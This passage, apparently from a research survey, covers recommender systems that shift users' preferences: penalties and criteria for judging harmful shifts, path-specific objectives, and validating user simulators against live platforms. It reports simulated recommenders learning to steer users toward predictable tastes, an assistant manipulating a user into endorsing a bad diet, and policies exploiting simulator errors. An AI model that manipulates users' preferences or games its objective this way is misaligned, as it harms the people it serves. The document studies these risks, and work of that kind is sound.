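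*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines a paper that reported changes in watch time of less than one percent from YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender. The paper did not test different discount factors, and its simulated users had no state that could change. The survey therefore leaves open whether looking ahead contributed to the gain.

Some researchers want longer horizons in order to protect users. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) criticizes platforms for pursuing engagement first and then applying short-sighted fixes to the harm. It proposes designing the recommender over an infinite horizon with an explicit model of how opinions change. Whether this protects users depends on whether the objective includes anything besides clicks.

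Similar questions arise for language models. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimizing these models for well-being, argues that feedback on single replies already favors immediate comfort over what helps people later. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), training over whole conversations consistently matched or beat training on single replies only when the simulated user was humanlike enough. That study measured the assistants' quality, not whether they manipulated anyone.

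## Deciding which preference shifts are harmful

Suppose a feed has turned Ana from a woodworker into a fan of celebrity feuds, and a researcher has to say whether it harmed her. Engagement can't settle this. Carroll and colleagues write the engagement from one choice as

uₜ · xₜ

where x is the item the user picked and u is the user's preferences at that moment. The preferences in this formula are whatever Ana has by then, so a feed that had completely rewritten them would score just as well, provided she liked what it showed her next.

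Real platforms rank by more than engagement. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified ranking formula that adds points for likely comments and shares and subtracts them for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. But every term describes the item or the immediate response to it, and none depends on what the user will want next month.

### Inferring preferences from choices

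Carroll and colleagues proposed that designers estimate the preference shifts a new policy would cause before deploying it. The estimates have to come from logged slates and choices.

Their model is a neural network that reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Real logs offer nothing to check this output against, so the model converts it into a prediction about behavior, using an assumed choice model:

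P(x) ∝ (share of the slate given to x) × exp(βx · u)

The number β sets how consistently people pick what they like. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

Without an assumed choice model, a run of feud clips in Ana's history could mean that she likes feuds or that she picks almost at random from slates full of them. Carroll and colleagues consider such an assumption nearly unavoidable, but it is much weaker than a complete handwritten transition model. When they gave the network a moderately wrong β, its estimates stayed close to those from an exact calculation using the true dynamics. The wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less well, so a company could detect the error in real logs.

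To forecast the effect of a policy that nobody has deployed, the simulator repeats four steps:

1. The network estimates the user's next preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The choice model draws a choice from that slate.
4. The simulator adds the slate and the choice to the history.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast for the whole population. As a run goes on, more of its history consists of slates that no logged user ever saw, so the forecast depends on how well the network generalizes. Because the old policy may already have changed the users in the logs, a second version of the method infers a user's initial preferences from their later behavior, then replays their history from the start under a different policy.

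### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues defined some "safe" preference shifts and flagged policies whose effects differed greatly from them, without trying to define a harmful shift. One reference point, which they call very crude, is the user's initial preferences, so that any change is suspect.

The other is the "natural" shift. Ideally, this would be how Ana's preferences would change if she could take in the entire catalogue without a recommender. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues instead used the changes that occur under random recommendations.

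The distance between the actual shift and a safe one is the expected value of

D = Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

summed over all steps. It measures how much more the user values the chosen items than they would have with the safe preferences. Say Ana now values a feud clip at 0.9. Her initial preferences put it at −0.4, and under random recommendations she would have come to value it at −0.2. The clip adds 1.3 to her distance from her initial preferences and 1.1 to her distance from the natural shift.

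The formula covers only items that Ana chooses. If she has lost her love of woodworking and the feed never offers any, the loss adds nothing to D. Positive and negative differences also cancel, so D is not strictly a distance. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could easily replace it.

The penalized objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Since both distances contain the engagement term, the objective simplifies to a weighted sum of the item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three values equally. Ana's feud clip then scores 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3, while a woodworking video worth 0.6 under all three scores 1.8.

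### Users who choose their preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are points on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for opposites. The users' preferences start clustered around 130°.

Their preferences change by a rule adapted from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who adopt worldviews partly for the satisfaction they expect from them. A person considering new preferences looks at what they would do if they adopted them, and values it at

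λ × (value by old preferences) + (1 − λ) × (value by new preferences)

Suppose Ana expects a feed with little woodworking. If she keeps her tastes, her viewing will be worth 4 to her. If she learns to love feuds, her viewing will be worth 9 by her new tastes but only 2 by her old ones. With weight λ on her old tastes, switching is worth 2λ + 9(1 − λ), which exceeds 4 when λ is below about 0.71. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues analyze a case with two possible actions and worldviews ranging from 0 to 1, where the best worldview to adopt is always 0 or 1.

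Carroll and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and made users more likely, but not certain, to adopt higher-value preferences. Their users also expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, so a feed can influence what users want by changing what they expect to see. In the printed rule, however, the item comes from the expected slate alone, whichever preferences the user adopts. The old-preferences term is then the same for every option, so it can't discourage users from changing their preferences. Anyone rebuilding the environment should check which version of the rule the code uses.

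The researchers also built in two attractor points by varying β around the circle, with a peak of 1 near 80° and a peak of 4 near 270°. Offered one item worth 1 and another worth 0, a user with a β of 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with a β of 4 picks it 98% of the time. Users near 270° are therefore the most predictable and yield the most engagement. Under random recommendations, users mostly drifted toward 80°. The long-horizon feed, with a discount factor of 0.99, instead drove them toward 270°, where an item is worth −0.77 by a typical user's initial preferences.

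### What the penalty changed

The table gives total scores per user, with the chosen items valued by each set of preferences.

| Policy | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

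Without the penalty, long-horizon training produced 31% more engagement than myopic training, so a company that looked only at engagement would deploy the long-horizon system. But measured by the users' initial preferences, what they watched had slightly negative value.

The penalty raised the long-horizon policy's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and kept users' preferences much closer to where they started. Engagement fell by 30%, to below that of even the ordinary myopic policy, though Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight. They also trained the policy to maximize the same combined score they judged it by, so the increase shows that the training worked but is not independent evidence that users were better off.

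The penalized long-horizon policy scored higher than the penalized myopic policy (16.05 to 12.90) because it could plan ahead to avoid preference shifts as well as to cause them.

### When the learned model does the scoring

These scores came from the simulator's true preferences. A company would have only the learned user model, which it would use both to train the policy and to judge the result. Carroll and colleagues also tried this and compared the model's estimates with the true values.

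| Trained in the learned model | Engagement, estimated / true | Initial, estimated / true | Natural, estimated / true | Combined, estimated / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 6.49 / 6.40 | −0.80 / −1.24 | 1.48 / −1.83 | 7.17 / 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.78 / 5.48 | 4.94 / 5.61 | 4.41 / 4.43 | 15.15 / 15.52 |

For the unpenalized policy, the learned model estimated a combined score of 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. Most of the error came from the natural-preference score, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. Its engagement estimate was almost exactly right. Engagement is the only one of these quantities that a company could compare with real behavior, so the model would have passed the only available check while badly understating the harm. The model was accurate for the penalized policy, where a warning was less necessary.

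As Carroll and colleagues emphasize, the estimates ranked penalized policies above unpenalized ones every time. But they reversed the order of two similar penalized policies. The one trained on the true users had a true score of 16.05 and an estimate of 14.87, while the one trained in the learned model had a true score of 15.52 and an estimate of 15.15. Estimates this rough can separate a very harmful policy from a mild one, but a company shouldn't use them to set a pass mark or to choose between close candidates.

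### Objections to safe shifts

Random recommendations may be a poor model of how preferences change naturally. Without a recommender, Ana would search for videos and ask her friends about them, not watch random items from the catalogue. Random feeds can also change people, as they did in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues present the random feed only as an approximation to having no recommender, with the advantage that it isn't optimized for any goal. Their method would work with another baseline, but the choice of baseline affects whether a feed is judged harmful.

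The penalty can also block good changes. If a feed led Ana to love astronomy, the distance formula would treat this exactly like a new love of feuds. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless policies. They intend a high distance to prompt investigation, and they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. Using the distance this way is reasonable when human reviewers examine the flagged policies, but a training penalty is applied without that review.

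Some researchers want recommenders to shift preferences on purpose, for instance to counter filter bubbles. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) observes that most earlier work of this kind does not make clear how the target tastes were chosen. The paper's own targets serve fairness between items, which is not the same as the user's interest.

A deeper objection is that people may have no fixed preferences to protect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their stated preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Carroll and colleagues concede that their "preferences" are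 only a hidden variable that explains momentary behavior, and that assuming fixed preferences is a limitation. For cases where preferences can't be observed, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do in one fixed situation after using each system. This partly answers the objection, because the comparison would still reveal a difference between two feeds without assuming that Ana has one true taste in videos.

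### When earlier and later selves disagree

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* asks which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve if it can change them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives will convert him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. Only the converted Bob would want the system to show him the theories, so no policy is best by both his original and his new preferences.

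We can't tell from the ratings alone which Bob to believe. If he had dreaded exercise and come to love it, the ratings could be the same, and many people would approve of the influence. A formula that uses only the ratings therefore can't separate the two cases, so someone has to make a moral judgment.

The paper compares eight criteria and finds a serious weakness in each.

| Criterion | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
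|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Can reward converting people |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving the natural course |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if they follow the natural course | Often allows only inaction |
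| Myopic | The person's now, one step at a time | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

The table includes both reference points that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022, and an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit is a problem for both. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable. Using his natural preferences gives the same result, because Derek would still want to be a poet without the system. The combined score from 2022 offers some protection, because one of its three terms accounts for Derek's current misery.

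The last criterion in the table is the paper's own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences the person could develop would rate its expected results at least as good as those of doing nothing. A feed that introduced Ana to astronomy would pass if she enjoyed the first videos a little and no version of her would rather have had no feed. Doing nothing always passes because it is as good as itself, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that passes. The paper suggests that this kind of result may be a reason to question whether to build the system.

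"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a feed, which has to show something. Kanwal and Tran add that a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. If Ana were addicted to gambling videos, a feed that helped her stop would count as a large influence. They suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting, so an educational system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor.

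### Removing the incentive

Another approach avoids ranking preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their main example is a user's preferences. They train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

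In their simplest illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. With a path-specific objective, training computes the reward as though the person stayed in the way whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will still take the short route.

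Ana's news feed works the same way. Training would compute its clicks as though she always clicked on 40% of matching articles. The five opposing articles would still reduce clicks, but her increased partisanship would never add any clicks in return, however long the horizon. Experiments on real people generally can't measure the effects needed for this calculation beyond a single step, but a simulator can.

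Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, where selection between learners had created an incentive to change users. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. They tried three assumptions about how interests would otherwise develop: that they stay fixed, that each user's favorite topic gains slightly at every step, or that they change as they would under random recommendations. Under all three, the method reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, eventually led to more drift than using no remedy.

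Some drift remained even under random recommendations, because these simulated users always become more interested in what they see. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not chosen to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. A path-specific objective would therefore stop a feed from cultivating Ana's taste for feuds to earn more reward later, but the feed could still cultivate it by accident. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues used also covers accidental shifts, but the system still gets some reward for causing shifts.

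### What users would endorse

Users might also judge for themselves which shifts are harmful. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. If Ana watches feuds every night but wishes she didn't, her clicks are evidence only of what she wants. Brown thinks recommenders that rely on such signals frustrate people's considered desires, but can also help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are. He favors recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions.

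Kanwal and Tran turn later endorsement into a formal test. A system passes if the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end, stays below a set limit. The danger is that the system may have shaped those final preferences. In another example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging better habits, and she ends up happy to eat badly and would endorse the result.

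Kanwal and Tran therefore combine endorsement with other limits. One caps how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences relative to a baseline. Another requires that the person's factual errors not grow, which would rule out telling Alice that her diet is harmless. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure these changes or where to set the limits, and they report no experiment. Researchers could apply such a test to a simulated user only if they first wrote rules for what that user would endorse, and the result would depend on those rules.

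Other criteria concern how a system influences people more than how much it changes them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulation by language models, considers whether the influence is hidden, exploits a weakness or targets an individual, and whether the person could reverse the resulting action. By this standard, a feed that waited until Ana was lonely to push feud clips would be unacceptable even if her tastes barely changed. Openly offering her an astronomy course would be acceptable, even if it changed her life. The user-tampering test, which compares a policy with one trained on users it cannot change, can show that a feed exploits its influence but not whether its methods are acceptable.

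The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar distinction between manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, and rational persuasion, which leads them to authentically endorse a new belief. It adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Two teams could therefore agree on every number in a simulation and still disagree about whether the feed had manipulated Ana. If they published the final score, what the feed showed her at each step, and how her preferences changed, readers could apply a different criterion without rerunning the simulation.

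## Fitting simulated users to data and testing them on live platforms

Simulated users that follow handwritten rules are enough to show that a recommender could learn to change people. But a company that wants to train a recommender in simulation and then deploy it needs simulated users who respond as its customers do, so it fits the simulated users to its logs of customer behavior.

### Learning a user from logs

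The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a model to predict each recorded action from what the person saw at the time. Its errors accumulate because one wrong prediction puts the simulated user in a situation the real user never faced, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. The logs also show how people responded to one particular recommender, which changes when a new policy is trained.

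In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) tried to solve both problems for product search on Taobao, one of the largest online shopping sites. Their simulated customer can buy, turn to the next page or leave. The search engine outputs a list of numbers that determines the order of the products, and it gets one point per purchase.

Shi and colleagues used an adversarial method, in which two models train against each other. A discriminator learns to tell simulated interactions from recorded ones, and the simulated customer earns reward for interactions that the discriminator wrongly classifies as real. They trained a stand-in for the search engine alongside the customer, so the customer would learn to respond to more than one engine. A separate adversarial model generates the customers and their search requests. Unmodified, this model produced mainly the most common types of customer,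 so they added terms to its training objective that reward variety and a realistic mix.

To see how long such a simulator stays useful, they built one from a single day's data, trained a search policy in it, and tested the policy in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over random sorting shrank faster when they built the training simulator with behavior cloning instead. In the test with data from a month later, the policy trained in the behavior-cloning simulator did worse than random sorting.

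In *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to learn what users want as well as what they do. They assumed that people choose items to maximize a personal reward, which depends on the item and their earlier clicks. One network imitates the user's choices, and another learns a reward function that scores the real choices above the imitated ones. Under the regularization they mostly used, the simulated user follows the logit choice model from the SlateQ environment, but with the learned reward in place of interest. Chen and colleagues prove that adversarial training with this regularization amounts to finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

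Because the reward depends on the user's history, a simulated listener can discover a singer, want more of her songs and eventually get bored. But Chen and colleagues treat the learned reward as both the user's satisfaction and the recommender's objective, so it can't show whether a change in tastes was good for the user. Engagement has the same limitation.

One study could not run a live experiment, so it trained a policy on a model of 2,500 users of a news service and tested it on a second model, fitted to 1,000 other users. With five articles per page, the policy got a click on 77% of pages, compared with 71% for a greedy policy built on the same user model and 48% for a standard click predictor. Testing on different users prevents the policy from succeeding by memorizing individuals. But both models learned from the same service's logs, so they may share mistakes.

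### Gaps in the logs and exploited errors

A learned user is unreliable in situations the logs don't cover. One remedy is to collect more varied logs. Shi and colleagues used about 400 million records from a part of Taobao where the search engine sorted products at random. However, random choice covers single recommendations much better than long sequences, such as the unbroken run of feud videos needed to change Ana's tastes.

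Training makes the simulator's errors more harmful, because a learning algorithm selects policies that score well, including those the simulator overrates. Suppose a company compares 100 feeds, each of which would really get ten minutes of viewing per visit. If the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one minute, the top-scoring feed will have an estimate of about 12.5 minutes on average, but will get only ten when deployed. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 100 policies, and the errors of a learned user simulator are often systematic, so the gap can be much larger.

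Shi and colleagues found that their simulator of Taobao was more realistic when the new policy resembled the old one, and that a powerful learning algorithm could easily find policies that did well in the simulator and poorly on the real site.

#### Staying close to the data

Their remedy was to penalize unusual actions. Most of the search engine's past actions had been short vectors, meaning that the numbers in them were small, so Shi and colleagues changed the reward to

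r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

where ‖a‖ is the length of the action vector, μ is the length at which the penalty begins and ρ sets its strength. They used μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1. An action of length 0.51 therefore has its reward divided by 1.5, and a purchase counts for 0.67 points instead of 1. On the real site, the penalized policy consistently sold more than the same algorithm without the penalty, both in number of items and in value.

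A policy that stays close to the old one, however, can't improve on it much. The penalty also complicates tests for manipulation. Showing a user nothing but feuds for five visits would depart sharply from most feeds' past behavior. If the researcher penalizes such departures, the test may miss a strategy that a deployed system would find, but without the penalty, the policy may be exploiting an effect that exists only in the simulator.

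#### Training across many simulators

Ekstrand's advice to rerun a simulation under a range of assumptions also applies to training. A researcher can fit several user models that explain the logs about equally well, then train one policy across all of them. The models will mostly agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are sparse. Suppose one feed gets 16, 8 and 6 minutes of viewing in three such models, while another gets 11 in each. A policy trained only in the first model would choose the first feed, but one trained across all three would choose the second, which averages 11 minutes rather than 10 and does not depend on one model being right.

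This protects against errors only if the models make different ones. If every model assumes that Ana's tastes are fixed, their forecasts will agree however much her tastes change. Simulating more users doesn't help either. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reduces the chance variation in a forecast but not the uncertainty about the user model itself.

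#### Using a different judge

A researcher can also evaluate a policy with a different user model from the one used to train it, so that exploiting the training model's errors doesn't automatically raise the score. Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) did this at Spotify in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their training model predicts whether a listener will finish a track from the track and the listener alone. Their evaluation model also uses the listener's responses to earlier tracks in the session. It was more accurate, but training a policy with it was much harder.

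In a test on public Spotify data, each policy put 15 tracks in order. The judge predicted 1.94 completed tracks for the trained policy, 0.98 for random order and 2.46 for a simple rule that ranked tracks by the training model's predictions. That rule is optimal in the training model, where order makes no difference, so reinforcement learning failed to find the best policy even there.

Ie and colleagues had similarly tested SlateQ on simulated users who read down the slate instead of weighing all the items together. The change slightly favored SARSA, which learns the value of the policy currently in use, over Q-learning, which learns the value of always taking the best next action. When users chose as SlateQ assumes, SARSA and the closest Q-learning version both earned 168.4 units per session. When users read down the slate, SARSA earned 166.8 and Q-learning 166.5. Ie and colleagues suggest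 that SARSA may be more robust to a wrong choice model, but a gap of 0.3 units is weak evidence for that.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) takes a related approach. A user model and a recommender generate click sequences together, and a discriminator helps train the recommender's policy.

### From the simulator to the live platform

Shi and colleagues trained a policy entirely in the Virtual Taobao simulator, then tested it live against two policies trained directly on the logs to imitate the search engine's actions that had led to purchases. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages sorted by the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two. Revenue rose by more than 2%. These results are good evidence that the simulator was useful for training, but they don't show how accurate its forecasts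 were, because Shi and colleagues published no simulated figures for the same comparison.

SlateQ's live test on YouTube is weaker evidence about simulation than it may appear, because it tested the algorithm without using the simulated users. Ie and colleagues tested the SARSA version, which in simulation had produced 1.3% more engagement than the comparable myopic policy, but for YouTube they trained it on the platform's own data.

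The live test ran for three weeks on a small share of users. The new policy used the same network design and inputs as YouTube's existing recommender, but predicted engagement over several days instead of immediate engagement. Because people visit at irregular intervals, it discounted a visit t days later by γ^(t/c), where c sets the time scale. Users with the new policy consistently spent more time per session than those with the existing recommender. The difference was statistically significant, but Ie and colleagues show its size only in a graph. The result agreed in direction with the simulation, but there is no reason to expect the simulated 1.3% improvement to carry over from 20 invented topics to YouTube.

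Tomasi and colleagues compared simulated and live scores for the same four policies. The week-long live test covered 2 million Spotify users and 4 million listening sessions. In simulation, random order scored lowest, a simple match between listener and track scored higher, and the trained policy and the ranking rule were roughly level at the top. The live results followed the same order.

Comparing four policies is a weak test of the simulator, particularly when one of them is random. The effect sizes are also hard to compare because Tomasi and colleagues rescaled the simulated scores to run from 0 to 1. The trained policy increased the number of completed tracks per session by 10% relative to Spotify's existing system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −27% to +47%. The simulator may have ranked the policies correctly, but the test did not establish that the best one improved on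 the existing system.

### Choosing onboarding questions at YouTube Music

Hsu and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of simulated and live numbers. When people join YouTube Music, it shows them a scrolling list of artists and asks them to select the ones they like. Choosing such questions is called preference elicitation. A bad policy is a serious problem here because each person goes through the process only once.

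Their simulated user has two parts. The first generates a new user's location, device and favorite artists. The second determines, for each artist shown, whether the user selects that artist and whether they continue. To learn what new users like, Hsu and colleagues looked at which artists earlier users had listened to most in the weeks after joining.

They then ran the simulated users through YouTube Music's production software, using test accounts and keeping the simulated data separate from real users' data. Bernardi and colleagues had noted that most simulation platforms require engineers to rewrite the recommender, so the version they test may differ from the one they deploy. Using the production software addressed this problem.

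The first test was of a new policy that favored artists the user was likely to select. The user model had learned only from data collected under the previous policy. The table shows the percentage change relative to the previous policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76 (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25 (−3.57 to 1.07) |
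| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36 (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17 (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78 (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation's estimates were closer to the launch results than the live experiment's on both measures. That is impressive, but the live experiment's intervals are so wide that chance could easily explain why its estimates were further off. The simulation's intervals are narrower, but they don't account for error in the user model.

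Next, Hsu and colleagues used the simulator to choose among three versions of this policy. The version they chose had a simulated gain in selection rate of 1.15% (interval −1.71% to 4.01%) and a gain of 2.06% in a live experiment (interval 0.20% to 3.92%). YouTube Music launched it.

A third test varied λ, the weight a policy gives to covering many kinds of music. Hsu and colleagues simulated nine new values, then tried three of them in a large live experiment. They also divided the live data into three periods to see how reliable smaller experiments would have been.

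| Weight on coverage | Simulated change in selections | Live change in selections |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% |
| λ = 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% |
| λ = 0.001 | +0.07% | −0.12% |

The simulation put the three policies in the right order, while only one of the three smaller experiments did. But a random ordering of three policies would be right one time in six, and the confidence intervals in both columns overlap heavily. For λ = 0.2, the simulated gain was three times the live one. The simulation also got the order wrong for the number of artists shown. It predicted that this number would increase most, by 0.75%, for λ = 0.001, but it fell by 0.29% in the live experiment.

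Hsu and colleagues attribute their success partly to testing policies that were not radically different from earlier ones. They also warn about a bias that can build up when a company uses simulation to decide what to test. A live experiment will reveal the mistake if the simulator overrates a policy, but nobody will run that experiment if the simulator underrates it. The remedy is to occasionally run live tests of policies that look poor in simulation.

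### One live experiment and eight simulators

Each of these companies reported on its own simulator, and a company whose simulator failed would have less reason to publish. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead checked eight simulators built on language models against the same live experiment, which had compared two ways of ranking products on a large Asian shopping platform. They gave each ranking to half of 10,000 simulated users and measured the difference in clicks per page view.

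The ranking that had done better live also did better in all eight simulators, but the size of the simulated effect ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the live one. The closest result, 0.71 times the live effect, came from the simulator that Zhao and colleagues had developed and trained on the platform's data. Two general-purpose models overestimated the effect, and the other five simulators produced less than a third of it.

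Accuracy on ordinary behavior was a poor guide to how well a simulator reproduced the live effect. Customer-R1 ranked second of nine simulators both at predicting a shopper's next action within a session and at matching the overall click rate, but it reproduced only 19% of the live effect. A simulator can match how often people click under one policy and still misjudge how much another policy would change their behavior, which is what the company wants to know.

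The agreement on direction also comes from a single pair of policies, so we can't tell from it how often these simulators would pick the worse policy. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) reports another favorable case, in which real users' engagement improved after the researchers tuned a recommender's settings in simulated experiments.

### Do offline scores predict performance?

Researchers without a platform usually rank algorithms by how well they predict logged ratings. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) used simulated users to test whether these offline scores predict how well an algorithm does once people use it. They evaluated eleven recommenders in six environments from RecLab, a simulation package they released with the paper. In the larger environments, each recommender trained on 100,000 ratings, then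 served simulated users and retrained until the total reached 200,000.

Recommenders with better offline scores generally earned higher ratings from the simulated users in all six environments. But among the most accurate recommenders, further gains in accuracy brought little benefit. The initial ratings came from randomly chosen pairs of users and items, so the data had none of the bias that an earlier recommender leaves in real logs. Offline scores would probably be less reliable on a real platform, and Krauth and colleagues cite several studies of deployed systems in which offline and online results disagreed.

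One of the recommenders showed everyone the most popular items. Its offline ranking score was close to that of random recommendations, but users rated its recommendations much higher than random ones in an environment where seeing a topic increases a user's interest in it. Average interest in each topic started at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and by the end it had risen above 4.5 for two topics. When Krauth and colleagues reran the experiment with fixed tastes, the advantage disappeared. The recommender had received higher ratings because it changed what users liked, an effect the offline scores could not measure.

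Krauth and colleagues conclude that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results with real people, but that poor results are strong evidence against an algorithm. The second claim is too strong if the simulated users behave differently from the real ones. In RecSim's comparison, for example, table-based Q-learning lost to the greedy recommender with one kind of simulated user and beat it with another.

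### What short engagement tests leave unchecked

| Live test | What it measured | Did the ranking carry over? | Did the size carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Taobao | Purchases and sales | The simulator-trained policy won | No simulated figure to compare |
| Ie and colleagues, YouTube | Engagement over three weeks | Same direction, but trained on real data | No live figure published in numbers |
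| Tomasi and colleagues, Spotify | Completed tracks over one week | Yes, for four policies | Not comparable |
| Hsu and colleagues, YouTube Music | Artists selected and shown during onboarding | For selections but not artists shown | Close in one test, mixed in another |
| Zhao and colleagues, shopping platform | Clicks per page view | Yes, for one pair of policies | From 0.004 to 2.15 times the live effect |

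All of these tests measured what people clicked, bought or played, and those with a stated length lasted at most three weeks. They can validate a choice model but provide almost no evidence about a transition model for preferences. Several of the simulators had no transition model to test. In Virtual Taobao, recommendations never change what customers want, and Spotify's training model treats each track separately.

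Hsu and colleagues go further and treat what people listen to in the weeks after joining as their true tastes. They acknowledge that the onboarding choices influence early recommendations, and so what people listen to, but expect this influence to fade over a longer period. This simplification is reasonable for choosing onboarding questions, but using it in a study of preference change would mean counting any tastes the recommender had created as ones the user already had.

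Slow changes are also too small for these tests to detect. Suppose a feed changes Ana's tastes so that she watches 0.1% more each week. After three weeks, she watches 0.3% more, which is less than the margin of error on any of the selection results in YouTube Music's large live experiment. After two years, she watches 11% more. A simulator with fixed tastes and one with this slow drift would both pass the three-week test, but only in the second could a feed increase her viewing by changing her tastes.

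A longer engagement test could detect the extra viewing but not its cause. A user model can forecast engagement accurately while getting preferences badly wrong, as happened with the learned model that Carroll and colleagues tested.

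## Comparing simulated effects with evidence from real users

A feed changes a user's tastes only if it shows them something they would not otherwise have watched and watching it changes what they want. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule for how watching changes preferences. Studies of real platforms have to measure that effect, and most observe only one of the two steps. Some record what a recommender shows to whom. Others control what people see and then measure their opinions or behavior.

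### Narrower listening on Spotify

The filter-bubble simulations gave conflicting results on whether recommendations narrow what one person consumes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on this question with 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home page offered each of them ten podcasts. A model chose the podcasts for one group using each person's music listening and demographic data. Each person in the other group got the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

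Personalization raised the number of podcasts people streamed by 28.9%. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its Shannon entropy,

−Σ s ln(s)

where s is the share of listening that goes to a category, such as comedy or true crime. An even split between two categories scores 0.69, and a 70–30 split scores 0.61. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalization, which is about the difference between those two splits. Meanwhile, listeners became less alike, and diversity across the whole group rose by 6%.

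Holtz and colleagues warn that the narrowing figure is not a causal estimate, because personalization also changed who listened. The extra streams came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, and these people streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each. One or two podcasts can't show much variety, so these newcomers may account for part of the lower average diversity.

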